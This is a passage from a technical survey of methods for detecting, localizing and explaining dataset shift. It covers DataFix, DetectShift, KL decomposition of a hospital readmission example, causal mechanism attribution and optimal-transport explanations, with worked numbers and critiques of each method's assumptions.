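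*Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* turned this idea into DataFix. Its classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees trained on random samples of the data. In each round, DataFix trains the forest on 80% of the records and tests it on the other 20%, five times over, so that every record serves once as a test record. From the results it estimates the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. The estimate is

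$$\hat D = 2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1,$$

where balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on source and on target records. It is 0 for a classifier at chance and 1 for a perfect one.

The forest also gives each feature an importance score, based on how well the splits on that feature separate the two labels. DataFix rescales the scores to add up to one, then deletes the highest-scoring features until their combined score reaches τD̂, where τ is a constant. It deletes only features with above-average scores. With τ = 0.1 and an accuracy of 80%, D̂ is 0.6, so DataFix deletes the top features that together account for 6% of the total importance. It deletes fewer features per round as the classifier gets worse. A larger τ makes DataFix faster, but in an example on image data, values above 0.1 led it to delete some features that had not shifted.

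The rounds end when D̂ is no more than 0.02, when half the features have been deleted, or when a round deletes nothing. DataFix then plots D̂ against the number of deleted features, smooths the curve and finds the point where it flattens. Deletions after that point reduced the difference very little, so DataFix removes those features from the list.

The researchers tested DataFix on the 12 datasets later used to test FSL-Net, including sensor readings, images, dog DNA and traits from the UK Biobank. They split each dataset at random into a source and a target and altered 5%, 10% or 25% of the target's features. Some alterations changed single features, such as by adding noise or reversing the values, while others shuffled columns to destroy correlations. DataFix had the best overall F-1 score against eight other methods, four of them versions of the conditional test. It still led when those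 four were given the true number of altered features.

A simple chi-squared ranking did better than DataFix when the researchers replaced categorical values with the predictions of a nearest-neighbour model, which can leave almost no shift to find. On 15 simulated datasets, each with 200 altered features out of 1,000, DataFix had its lowest scores on three of the four in which only correlations changed. It did worst when the altered features kept their correlations with each other and lost only those with the remaining features, as happens when a block of columns is attached to the wrong rows. Each block still matches the source by itself, so the classifier needs features from both to detect the shift, and it can assign importance to either. Tree-based classifiers did better than logistic regression, which adds up the separate contributions of the features and so can detect little when only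 a correlation changes.

These tests were easier than live monitoring in one respect, because a random split spreads any natural drift evenly over source and target, like the shuffled condition in which the conditional test also did well. The stopping rule is also weak with small samples. A D̂ of 0.02 means a balanced accuracy of 51%. By a simple binomial calculation, pure guessing would beat that more than one time in five on the dog DNA dataset, which has only 1,444 records, so DataFix could begin deleting features when nothing had shifted.

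DataFix can also repair the features it lists by replacing their values with ones that a newly trained classifier classifies as source values. On a dataset of molecules, a model trained only on repaired features had a balanced accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.95 for one trained on the same features before the damage. Such repair is useful after a data-processing error, but if customers have really become less active, it would hide that change.

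Retraining makes DataFix slow. Barrabés and colleagues report that it took up to 13 hours on the UK Biobank traits and 9 hours on the dog DNA, while FSL-Net, which needs no retraining, took 2 and 12 minutes respectively. FSL-Net also avoids computing a full table of covariances, which would have about 39 billion entries for the 198,473 features of the dog DNA. Instead, it takes weighted sums of neighbouring columns within each record, sets negative results to zero and averages over the records. The column order is arbitrary, so the researchers shuffled it during training to make the network less sensitive to it.

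Most of FSL-Net's accuracy comes from its learned part. Applying a cut-off to simple summaries of each feature, such as means and histograms, gave an average F-1 score of 0.31. Training a network to interpret the same summaries raised the score to 0.71, and the complete system scored 0.89. DataFix was better than FSL-Net at finding faint noise and continuous values replaced by nearest-neighbour predictions, but FSL-Net was better when the replaced values were categorical.

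### Explaining a classifier of time

A domain classifier can provide more than a ranking of features. In *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) proposed training a model to predict when a record was collected, then applying any existing method for explaining models. Drift is a dependence between the data and time, so whatever a good model uses to predict time is part of the drift.

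The choice of explanation method depends on what the operator wants to know. Permutation importance describes the drift as a whole, not individual records. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the classifier's predictions near a single record to show which features mark that record as old or new. A *counterfactual* is a changed version of a record that the classifier would assign to the other period, such as the same pump reading with the pressure three units lower. An engineer can understand that without knowing anything about classifiers, but Hinder and colleagues warn that counterfactuals take a lot of computation and are not unique. They also resemble adversarial examples, which are tiny alterations that change a model's prediction without reflecting a meaningful difference.

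The scheme also covers changes that have no clear "before" and "after". Suppose time runs from 0 to 1 and a valve is open only during the middle third. Comparing the first and second halves of the data reveals no change, since the valve is open for a third of each. Predicting the average time from the valve's position also fails, because that average is 0.5 for both positions. The average squared time does differ, at 0.26 when the valve is open and 0.37 when it is closed. Hinder and colleagues therefore train the model to predict several powers of time at once (t, t², t³ and so on). A model such as a decision tree then divides the data into regions within which only the frequency of records varies over time.

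All these explanations describe only the drift that the model has learned. If two features carry the same information about time and the model uses only one, a counterfactual may change that one and leave the other unchanged, which could produce a record that no working pump would generate.

### Choosing features by test power

A classifier is trained to be right about as many records as possible, which is not quite the aim of a two-sample test. Variable selection for kernel tests aims directly at *power*, the probability that the test detects a real difference. A *kernel* is a function that measures how similar two records are. Giving each feature j a weight w_j ≥ 0 produces, for example,

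$$k_w(a,b) = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_j w_j\,(a_j-b_j)^2\Bigr).$$

A feature with a weight of zero has no effect. The squared maximum mean discrepancy is the average similarity between two source records, plus that between two target records, minus twice that between a source and a target record:

$$\text{MMD}^2_w = \mathbb{E}[k_w(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k_w(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k_w(x,y)].$$

With n records in each dataset, the estimate of this quantity is roughly normal when the distributions differ, with a standard deviation of σ_w/√n. If the test raises an alarm when n times the estimate exceeds a threshold c, its power is approximately

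$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\text{MMD}^2_w}{\sigma_w} - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma_w}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The second term shrinks as n grows, so the analyst looks for the weights that maximize the ratio MMD²_w/σ_w. For large n, doubling this ratio is worth about as much as having four times the records. To get a short list, the analyst also penalizes the sum of the weights or limits how many can be above zero. Choosing the weights on one half of the data and testing on the other half keeps the p-value valid.

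Duplicate features are still a problem. If features 1 and 2 are identical, the kernel depends on their weights only through the sum w₁ + w₂, so every way of dividing the weight between them gives the same power and the same penalty. A limit on the number of features would discard one copy, which is sensible for someone who wants the most sensitive test from the fewest features. An operator looking for every damaged column would do better with iterative removal.

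### Electrocardiograms from three devices

Springer and Laio (2026), in *Unsupervised Domain Shift Detection with Interpretable Subspace Attribution*, also assign weights to features, but they start from the records. For each record, their method counts how many of its nearest neighbours come from the same dataset. If the datasets are equally large and have the same distribution, each neighbour is equally likely to come from either one, so the chance that a target record's ten nearest neighbours are all target records is 1 in 1,024. The method extracts the records with the least likely neighbourhoods until those of the remaining records look like the result of chance. It then searches for feature weights that give the extracted records as many neighbours as possible from their own dataset, with a penalty to keep the list of features short.

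The first tests of the method used artificial data with 20 features and 50,000 background records in each dataset. One experiment shifted one of four clusters along three features, by distances from 0 to 0.5. The method selected nothing at distances of 0 and 0.05, made some mistakes at 0.1, and selected almost exactly the right three features from 0.2 onward. The other experiment added a small group of records to one dataset that were anomalous in only five features. The results were erratic with 100 to 150 added records but stable from about 250, or 0.5% of the data.

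A neural-network domain classifier did badly on the small group. Few of the added records were among the 400 it ranked as most typical of the target, probably because such a small group barely affects accuracy. With 300 added records, the total variation distance is at most 0.006, so even the best possible classifier would have a balanced accuracy of at most about 50.3%. DataFix's stopping rule would treat that as no shift. However, this result is for one classifier, which Springer and Laio judged on finding records rather than ranking features, and they say their comparison is not exhaustive.

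They then tested the method on electrocardiograms of healthy people, recorded on three models of device and each described by 782 features, such as the heights and durations of waves. They built pairs of groups with the same mix of ages and sexes but different mixes of devices, and did not give the method the device names. In four comparisons, the method extracted about 3% to 6% of the recordings, and these came disproportionately from the devices more common in one group than in the other.

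The method selected between 120 and 140 features in each comparison. Nobody knows which features the devices actually alter, so the researchers could check only whether similar comparisons gave similar lists. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of features on both divided by the number on at least one. When they slightly changed the mix of devices in one comparison, the new list had an overlap of 0.86 with the old one. Three of the four lists overlapped with one another by at least 0.79, but the remaining list overlapped with them by only about 0.25. Two random lists of 130 features would overlap by about 0.09. The lists are far from random, but their consistency does not prove them right, because a method that always favoured the same wrong features would also be consistent.

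Springer and Laio regard the ability to find such broad shifts as an advantage. It helps with detection, but an operator can't do much with a list of 120 wave measurements. They also caution that the groups may differ in other ways, such as body build or electrode placement. And if a weak shift affects only a few of many features, the first stage may extract no records, leaving no data for the feature search. A hospital could act on knowing that the recordings came from different machines, but the researchers learned this from the device names, which they consulted afterwards. If the data include such a column, an analyst should give it to the domain classifier along with the measurements.

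## Which conditional distribution changed

A list of changed features does not show whether the inputs still predict the outcome in the same way. To find out, an analyst can split the joint distribution into factors and compare each factor in the source and the target. The hospital example has already used both ways of splitting it:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

### Two accounts of the hospital's shift

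Comparing the factors requires a measure of change that works for all of them. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the target distribution q from the source distribution p is

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{x,y} q(x,y)\,\log\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}.$$

It is zero only if the two distributions are equal. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

| Patients | Source share (p) | Target share (q) | log(q/p) | q × log(q/p) |
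|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, readmitted | 8% | 5% | −0.47 | −0.024 |
| A, not readmitted | 72% | 45% | −0.47 | −0.212 |
| B, readmitted | 6% | 20% | 1.20 | 0.241 |
| B, not readmitted | 14% | 30% | 0.76 | 0.229 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 0.234 |

The total divergence of 0.234 nats splits exactly into one part for each factor, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The part for a conditional distribution is the divergence at each value of the conditioning variable, averaged over the target distribution. The readmission rate in group A did not change, so its divergence is zero. In group B the rate rose from 30% to 40%, which gives a divergence of 0.0226 nats. Half the target patients are in group B, so the part for P(Y|X) is 0.011 nats.

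| Factoring | First factor | Second factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X)P(Y\|X) | Mix of groups: 0.223 | Readmission given group: 0.011 | 0.234 |
| P(Y)P(X\|Y) | Readmission rate: 0.042 | Group given readmission: 0.192 | 0.234 |

Both accounts are correct. On the first, 95% of the change is a covariate shift. On the second, 82% is a change in the mix of patients within the readmitted and non-readmitted groups.

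The sizes are also easy to misread. A part of 0.011 nats represents ten more readmissions per hundred B patients, even though the number looks negligible. In samples of 1,000 patients each, an ordinary comparison of the two B rates would typically give a p-value of about 0.01. The size given to an outcome shift also depends partly on the covariate shift. If B patients had remained 20% of the total, the same rise in their readmission rate would have contributed only 0.0045 nats.

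### Five hypotheses in one framework

*A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) introduces DetectShift, a method that estimates all of these divergences and tests whether each is zero. For each of its five null hypotheses, it creates artificial datasets in which that hypothesis holds.

| Distribution that stays the same under the null hypothesis | Name of the shift in the paper | How DetectShift creates artificial data |
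|---|---|---|
| P(X,Y) | Total dataset shift | Shuffles the "source" and "target" labels |
| P(X) | Feature shift | Shuffles the labels |
| P(Y) | Response shift | Shuffles the labels |
| P(X\|Y) | Conditional shift, type 1 | Shuffles the labels among records with the same outcome |
| P(Y\|X) | Conditional shift, type 2 | Replaces target outcomes with random draws from a model of P(Y\|X) |

The estimates come from domain classifiers, which predict the probability that a record is from the target. One uses the inputs and the outcome, another only the inputs, and a third only the outcome. When the outcome has few values, simple frequencies can replace the third classifier. With equal numbers of source and target records, the odds that a record is from the target equal q/p. A good classifier would give a readmitted B patient a 77% probability of being from the target, so the odds would be 3.33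 and their logarithm would be the 1.20 in the table. Averaging these logarithms over held-out target records gives the divergence.

This works for P(X,Y), P(X) and P(Y), but DetectShift obtains the two conditional divergences by subtraction, such as 0.234 − 0.223 = 0.011 for P(Y|X). A small difference between two large estimates is sensitive to errors in either one. Here, a 5% error in either estimate would be as large as the result.

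To get a p-value, DetectShift recomputes the statistic on, for example, 100 artificial datasets. If k of them give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/101. Shuffling labels among patients with the same outcome preserves any change in the readmission rate, so such a change does not affect the test for P(X|Y). If the outcome is continuous, the analyst must first divide it into bins, and the test then controls false alarms only approximately.

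The test of P(Y|X) depends on the model that supplies the artificial outcomes. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the test's false-alarm rate can exceed the chosen level by up to the model's error, measured over all the held-out target records together. A slight error in the model can therefore matter more as the number of records grows.

The same model can also make the test miss a real shift, because DetectShift fits it to source and target records together. In the hospital example, group B's readmission rate rose from 30% in the source period to 40% in the target period. With 1,000 patients from each period, the combined rate for group B is 37%, so the test would compare the real target rate of 40% with artificial outcomes at 37%. With another 1,000 target patients held out for testing, that gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, so the test would miss the shift more than half the time.

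In simulations with 2,500 training and 2,500 test records from each distribution, DetectShift's tests gave false alarms at about the intended 5% rate. Each test detected shifts in its own distribution and did not react to shifts in the other factor of the same factorization of the joint distribution. DetectShift did about as well as other methods on P(X) and P(Y) and clearly better on both conditional distributions. The setup favored its test of P(Y|X), which used the true source distribution instead of a fitted model. DetectShift also used logistic regression, which suits the simulated data, while the competing conditional tests used boosted trees.

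The tests on images show why it helps to look at both factorings. In one, the researchers mixed a growing share of USPS digits into MNIST, another collection of handwritten digits. DetectShift found changes in P(X) and P(X|Y) but none in P(Y) or P(Y|X), which suggests a pure covariate shift. Reweighting the training images accordingly improved a classifier's predictions. In another experiment, they divided each class of images or product reviews unevenly between source and target, which changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y). DetectShift found a change in every distribution except P(X|Y). An analyst who had tested only P(X) and P(Y|X) would have reported changes in both, even though the researchers had changed only P(Y) directly.

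Maia Polo and colleagues also followed Brazilian credit records from August 2019 to May 2020, where the outcome was whether a borrower would fall 30 days behind on a debt within three months. P(X) moved steadily away from the source from the start. From February 2020, when the three-month outcomes began to cover the pandemic, changes in P(Y) and P(Y|X) made up a larger part of the total shift. They suggest that banks' relief measures were responsible, but they call this speculation, and the divergences cannot confirm it.

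### Comparing outcomes among similar records

A test of P(Y|X) can avoid fitting a complete model of the outcome by comparing target records only with source records that have similar inputs. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) does this with conformal inference, which measures how unusual a record is by ranking its score among those of reference records.

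The analyst first splits both datasets in half and trains classifiers on one half to estimate a score, which is the probability of an outcome given the inputs in the target data divided by the same probability in the source data. In group B, the score is 0.40/0.30 = 1.33 for readmission and 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 for no readmission. On the other half, each target record gets a *localized conformal p-value*, which is the share of source records with scores at least as high, with more weight on source records whose inputs are closer to the target record's.

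If P(Y|X) has not changed, a target record's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among those of similar source records, and the p-values average 0.5. In group B, a target patient scores higher than a source patient with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, scores lower with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and ties with probability 0.54. The method breaks ties at random, so the average p-value is 0.18 + 0.54/2 = 0.45 in group B, compared with 0.5 in group A.

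The test statistic takes every pair of one source and one target record, with scores V₁ and V₂. It adds up

$$H(x_1,x_2)\,\bigl(\tfrac12 - \mathbf{1}\{V_2 < V_1\}\bigr),$$

where H is large for similar inputs and the indicator is 1 if the source score is higher. After division by its standard error, the average approximately follows a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis, and a large positive value is evidence of an outcome shift. An earlier test by Hu and Lei instead reweights the whole source so that its inputs match those of the target.

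The main choice is how similar two records must be. If the neighbourhood is too wide, the method compares dissimilar patients, and a covariate shift can look like an outcome shift. If it is too narrow, few records remain. Halving the width in each of ten dimensions leaves roughly a thousandth as many neighbours. The approximation to the normal distribution also requires either that P(X) has not changed or that the classifiers estimate the score accurately enough. After a covariate shift, the approximation depends on the second condition, which an analyst can't easily check.

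### From factors to mechanisms

Knowledge of causes can settle which factoring to use. A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. The *parents* of a variable are its direct causes. If the graph includes all common causes, the joint distribution has one factor for each variable:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(X_j \mid \text{parents of } X_j).$$

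Each factor is a *causal mechanism*, a process that can change while the others stay the same. A hospital can change its discharge policy without changing who its patients are, so readmission given group can be a mechanism. The mix of groups among readmitted patients is not a mechanism, because it can change when either admissions or care changes. So if a patient's group affects readmission, the first factoring is the causal one.

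Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into an attribution method in *Why did the distribution change?* They label each record by dataset and test whether each variable is independent of that label given the variable's parents. If it is, they treat the variable's mechanism as unchanged and give it a contribution of zero. The test by Kulinski and colleagues also conditions on a variable's effects, which is why working sensors can fail it.

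The KL divergence of the joint distribution splits into one part per mechanism, as in the hospital. But an operator is more likely to ask why a single quantity changed, such as the average readmission rate, and that change doesn't split as simply. The method therefore replaces source mechanisms with target mechanisms one at a time and recalculates the quantity after each replacement. The effect of each replacement can depend on the order. Replacing the mix of groups first raises the hospital's rate from 14% to 20%, and replacing the readmission rates then raises it to 25%. In the opposite order, the rate goes from 14% to 16% and then to 25%.

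| Order of replacement | Mix of groups | Readmission given group |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of groups first | 6 points | 5 points |
| Readmission given group first | 9 points | 2 points |
| Shapley value | 7.5 points | 3.5 points |

The outcome shift now accounts for 32% of the change, compared with 5% of the KL divergence, with the same data and graph. A mechanism's contribution can also be negative if its change partly cancels the effect of another. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies the same procedure to a model's drop in performance.

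Budhathoki and colleagues simulated an outcome equal to the sum of up to four independent inputs plus noise, then shifted the averages of randomly chosen variables. The estimated contributions were close to the truth with linear regression, but with boosted trees, which do not assume a linear relationship, the errors grew with the size of the shift. These simulations test only the estimation, because the researchers supplied the correct graph and every order of replacement gives the same answer when effects simply add up.

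They also used the method to explain the difference in income between men and women in 30,718 records from a 1994 American census dataset. They used a statistical search to find which variables were connected and their own knowledge to choose the directions. In the graph, education affects occupation and income, and occupation affects income. The method attributed nearly all of the difference in the share earning over $50,000 to a difference in the distribution of occupation given education. That is plausible, but nobody knows the correct attribution, and the graph omits variables such as age and working hours that could affect both occupation and income.

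Researchers disagree about whether to average over the orders. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) also describes an attribution that follows one causal order, which would assign 6 points to the hospital's mix of groups and 5 to readmission given group. This attribution takes much less computation than exact Shapley values. With 20 inputs and an outcome, it requires estimates for 20 combinations of mechanisms instead of about two million.

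Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, go further and argue that Shapley values are wrong when the variables have a unique causal order, because they average over impossible orders. Their simulations favour attribution that follows the causal order, but the paper defines the true contribution that way, so the simulations can't establish whether Shapley values are wrong. The causal order of the variables also doesn't determine the order in which their mechanisms changed. For example, a patient belongs to a group before being readmitted, but the hospital may have changed its discharge policy before its mix of patients changed.

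### Finding changed mechanisms without the graph

Analysts often lack a reliable causal graph. In *iSCAN*, Chen, Bello and colleagues (2023) find the changed mechanisms without learning the whole graph. They assume that each variable is a nonlinear function of its parents plus independent, essentially Gaussian noise.

The method starts with a *leaf*, a variable that causes none of the others. A leaf x_j with parents PA_j and noise variance σ² appears in the logarithm of the joint density only through the term

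$$-\frac{\bigl(x_j - f_j(\mathrm{PA}_j)\bigr)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Differentiating twice with respect to x_j gives −1/σ², which is the same for every record. A variable that affects others also appears inside their nonlinear functions, so the second derivative with respect to it varies from record to record. A variable is therefore a leaf if this second derivative has zero variance across records.

iSCAN uses the same calculation to detect changed mechanisms. It finds a variable that is a leaf in both datasets and repeats the calculation on the pooled data. The second derivative is still constant if the leaf's mechanism is the same in both datasets, but it varies if the mechanism changed, because the pooled data then mix two different distributions of the leaf given its parents. iSCAN records the result, deletes the leaf and finds the next one. Estimates are never exactly constant, so the analyst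 has to set a cut-off.

Chen and colleagues tested iSCAN on simulated networks of 10 to 50 variables, with 500 records from each distribution and changes to a fifth of the mechanisms. Its F-1 score was higher than those of the competing methods, including Budhathoki and colleagues', and fell less in networks where a few variables had many connections. The simulations favoured iSCAN because all the functions were nonlinear and the noise was additive, though some of the noise was not Gaussian. On gene data from ovarian cancer, iSCAN identified two genes that at least one earlier method had also found, but there was no known answer to check against. The method would not suit the hospital, whose variables are yes-or-no categories. It is also slow on large datasets, because doubling the number of records multiplies the computing time by about eight.

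Some methods rely on the *sparse mechanism shift hypothesis*, the assumption that a change in conditions alters only a few of the mechanisms. iSCAN can find the changed variables without this assumption. The assumption does help in an optional second stage, which looks for arrows that exist in one dataset but not the other, because that stage examines only the variables already found to have changed.

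Other methods use the hypothesis to choose between graphs, and prefer the one in which the fewest mechanisms changed. This would work in the label-shift experiment of Maia Polo and colleagues, where only P(Y) changed under one factoring and both factors changed under the other. It fails in the hospital example, where both factors changed under both factorings. The hypothesis may also be unrealistic for large businesses. Budhathoki and colleagues argue that mechanisms always change in a large system such as a supply chain, because teams keep altering the software. They therefore measure how much each change contributes instead of only listing the changes.

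### Wrong arrows and hidden causes

Budhathoki and colleagues left open how errors in the graph affect their attribution. In the hospital example, reversing one arrow changes the result substantially. If the analyst draws the arrow from readmission to group, readmission has no parents, so the method attributes all 11 points to readmission's own mechanism and none to the mix of groups, which accounts for 7.5 points under the correct graph. Omitting the arrow has the same effect. The analyst can detect a missing arrow from the data, because group and readmission are clearly related, but not a reversed one, because either direction can reproduce any joint distribution of two variables.

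Zhou and colleagues found similar failures in simulated sales data with prices, page views, conversion rates (the share of views that lead to a sale) and revenue. With the correct graph and 100 records per period, the method identified the right causes in the right order, even when the variables were only weakly related, but it failed with 30 records, about a month of daily data.

They then reversed the arrows among price, page views and conversion rate. Only the price mechanism had changed, but the method attributed the change to others, and it identified more wrong causes than a simple accounting formula that ignores causation. A test for incorrect graphs could not help, because such tests check variables that should be independent according to the graph, and this graph connected every pair. In another simulation, they left out the arrows among the three variables. The test could have detected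 this error, but it did not reject the graph, and the attribution was wrong again.

A graph learned from data is therefore a weak foundation for the method, but *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) still ranks mechanisms by applying the attribution to a learned graph.

Hidden common causes can make the method give wrong answers even when every arrow in the graph is right. Zhou and colleagues list them as a danger but do not simulate them, and Chen and colleagues assume there are none. Suppose A is planned admissions, B is emergency admissions, and the hospital does not record how ill its patients are. One in eight mildly ill patients and seven in eight severely ill patients arrive as emergencies. Among emergency patients, 20% of the mildly ill and 43% of the severely ill return, while 10% of planned patients return, however ill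 they are.

If the share of severely ill patients rises from 10% to 50% and nothing else changes, emergency admissions go from 20% to 50% of the total, and their readmission rate goes from 30% to 40%. A change in one mechanism has thus produced the figures in the hospital's original table. The method would attribute all 11 points to severity if the graph included it. Without severity, it attributes 7.5 points to the mix of admissions and 3.5 to readmission given the type of admission. A test of P(Y|X) would correctly report a change among emergency patients, but a manager would be wrong to take it as a sign of worse care.

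## Describing a shift as a movement of data

Once an operator knows which feature or mechanism changed, a transport map shows how its values changed. The map moves the source records so that they resemble the target records. Even the usual comparison of two averages can be read as a map that adds the difference in means to every source record.

Of the many maps that fit the same two samples, *optimal transport* chooses the one that moves the points least. With squared distance as the cost, it finds the map T that minimizes

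$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\bigl[\|x-T(x)\|^2\bigr] \quad\text{such that } T(x) \text{ has the target distribution } q.$$

When patients aged 40 and 60 are replaced by patients aged 50 and 70, adding ten years to everyone gives an average squared change in age of 100. Moving the 40-year-old to 70 and the 60-year-old to 50 gives (900 + 100)/2 = 500. Optimal transport is the movement with the lowest average, which here is adding ten years to everyone. That lowest average is the *squared Wasserstein distance*, W²(p,q).

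The optimal map can send every record in a different direction, which makes it useless as a summary. Kulinski and Inouye therefore search only within a family Ω of maps that people can understand. Such a family may contain no map that reproduces the target exactly, so they replace the strict requirement with a penalty:

$$\min_{T\in\Omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\bigl[\|x-T(x)\|^2\bigr] + \lambda\, W^2\bigl(T(p),\,q\bigr).$$

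The first term is the amount of movement, and the second is the distance that remains between the moved source and the target. A larger λ puts more weight on a close match. Recomputing the Wasserstein distance for every candidate map would be slow, so the method instead computes the unrestricted optimal map T* once, from the samples, and penalizes the average squared distance between T(x) and T*(x). This penalty is provably never smaller than the one it replaces.

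To show how much of the shift a simple map captures, they define

$$\text{PercentExplained} = 1 - \frac{W^2(T(p),\,q)}{W^2(p,\,q)}.$$

The score is 100% if the moved source matches the target and 0% if nothing moves. It is negative if the map leaves the source farther from the target than before.

### Moving only a few features

A *k-sparse map* changes at most k features. The algorithm first selects the k features whose means differ most between source and target. It then either shifts each selected feature by its difference in means or sets each record's selected features to the values that T* assigns them.

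Suppose the target is the source with 3 added to the first feature, 1 to the second and 0.5 to the third. The squared Wasserstein distance is 3² + 1² + 0.5² = 10.25.

| Features moved | Squared distance remaining | PercentExplained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.25 | 0% |
| First | 1.25 | 88% |
| First and second | 0.25 | 98% |
| All three | 0 | 100% |

The ranking of features depends on their units, so an operator who reasonably stops at one feature could pick a different one after a unit conversion. If the second feature is a length in centimetres and someone converts it to millimetres, its shift becomes 10 and the squared distance becomes 109.25. That feature then ranks first and explains 92% of the squared distance, while the feature that ranked first before explains 8%.

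Kulinski and Inouye warn that an explanation can mislead if the features are scaled in a way the operator does not expect. The common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation in the source. This makes the units irrelevant, but it assumes that a move matters in proportion to the feature's usual variation. If the three standard deviations are 6, 0.5 and 1, the standardized shifts are 0.5, 2 and 0.5, and the second feature explains 89%. The assumption is less sensible if the second feature is a very stable reading that moved by a harmless amount.

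Because the algorithm selects features by their means, it also misses changes that leave the means the same. In the three-sensor network with one replayed sensor, none of the means change, so the ranking would depend on sampling noise. The appendix to Kulinski and Inouye's paper suggests a better rule for maps that use T*, which is to select the features that T* moves most. Under optimal transport, the replayed sensor accounts for 66% of the squared distance and each working sensor for 17%.

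Categories cause a different problem. If the hospital's groups are coded as A = 0 and B = 1, and readmission as 0 or 1, the difference in means for the group column is 0.30. A mean shift therefore adds 0.30 to every patient's group value, giving 0.30 or 1.30, neither of which is a group. This shift explains only 22% of the squared distance. The optimal map instead changes 30% of the patients from A to B, which explains 73%, and 11% from "not readmitted" to "readmitted", which explains the other 27%.

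Even the better description is odd, because it has patients changing groups when the hospital actually admitted different people. The map also shows the extra readmissions as a separate movement, although under the causal account more than half of them came from the change in patient mix. Kulinski and Inouye warn that readers may mistake such a map for a causal explanation.

### Ten words out of 30,000

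The two kinds of k-sparse map differ greatly in Kulinski and Inouye's experiment on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity and for the groups of people they concern. Each comment is represented as a list of counts, one for each of about 30,000 words in the vocabulary. A full comparison of means would give the operator all 30,000 differences, with no cutoff for how many to read.

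| Shift | First ten words, mean shift | First ten words, values from T* |
|---|---|---|
| Comments about women → comments about men | 2.8% | 16.8% |
| Non-toxic → toxic, about women | 0.3% | 10.5% |
| Non-toxic → toxic, about men | 0.4% | 12.3% |

Adding "man" to some comments explains 6.9% of the first shift. Adding "men" and removing "woman" brings the total to 10.8%, and the next seven words contribute only six more percentage points. A mean shift does worse because it adds the same fraction of a word to every comment.

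Kulinski and Inouye infer from the lists for toxic comments that such comments tend to attack individuals more than groups, because singular words become more common and plural ones less so. They also infer that "racist" is more characteristic of toxic comments about men, but that word comes from a list that explains 0.4% of the shift. These inferences are useful leads that a moderator could check by counting the words in each set of comments, but they are weak evidence for a policy.

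PercentExplained can be low even when the explanation has missed nothing important. With 30,000 features, two random samples of comments can be far apart even if they come from the same source, because hardly any two comments use the same words. Kulinski and Inouye acknowledge that optimal transport computed from samples is a poor approximation in high dimensions. Sampling noise can also inflate the score. If the analyst lets every feature take its value from T*, the score is 100% by construction, whether or not the underlying distributions differ.

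The method is easier to use on data with fewer features. Kulinski and Inouye compared 443 benign breast tumours with 239 malignant ones, using nine measurements of each. Mean shifts in four measurements explained about half of the squared distance, and mean shifts in all nine explained nearly 80%. The rest came from changes in the spread or shape of the distributions.

### Moving each cluster by its own vector

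One vector for all records can hide opposite movements. If one group of customers spends $20 more and an equally large group spends $20 less, the mean doesn't change. A *k-cluster map* moves each of k clusters by its own vector.

Clustering the two datasets separately and then pairing the clusters can produce bad matches. The source might have one large and one small cluster where the target has two of equal size. The algorithm therefore pairs the records before it clusters them:

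1. Find the optimal map T* from source to target.
2. Join each source record to the target record that T* assigns to it, which gives a list twice as long as either record.
3. Run k-means clustering on these joined records.
4. For each cluster, subtract the average source half from the average target half. The result is the cluster's vector.

To apply the map, the analyst finds the source average closest to a record and adds that cluster's vector.

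Kulinski and Inouye used the method on the 1994 American census data, with men as the source, women as the target, and three features: age, years of education, and whether income exceeds $50,000. The comparison of means showed that women were 20 percentage points less likely to have a high income. Using four clusters gave more detail, and a fifth improved the match very little. In one cluster, of middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, nearly 100% of the men had a high income, compared with 38% of the women. They suggest that someone designing a programme against gender inequality could focus on this group.

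The fall of about 60 points is not the income gap between men and women of the same age and education, because income is one of the features that define the clusters. A cluster in which nearly all the men earn over $50,000 leaves out similar men who earn less. Suppose that 60 of 100 middle-aged male graduates have a high income, compared with 25 of 100 middle-aged female graduates, a gap of 35 points. If the 60 high-earning men form a cluster, optimal transport matches 25 of them to high-earning women and 35 to low-earning women. The share of high earners in the cluster then drops from 100% to 42%, a fall of 58 points. A researcher can measure the gap itself by defining the group by age and education alone.

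The algorithm also returns k clusters even if the data contain none. For example, if the source is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target between 1 and 2, every record moves by 1, but with k = 4 the method still cuts the range into four pieces and reports nearly the same vector four times. Kulinski and Inouye warn that an operator could waste time looking for a meaning in such clusters. The amount of computation also grows at least with the square of the number of records, so the method is practical only for thousands of records.

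Kulinski and Inouye suggest replacing clusters with decision trees, which would give each set of records a readable rule. In *ShapShift*, Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) use tree rules to answer the narrower question of why a model's average prediction changed. A typical answer is a change in the share of employed loan applicants who earn under $50,000. They report that, on hundreds of shifts in American census data, their method balances simplicity, faithfulness and completeness better than the other methods they adapted for comparison.

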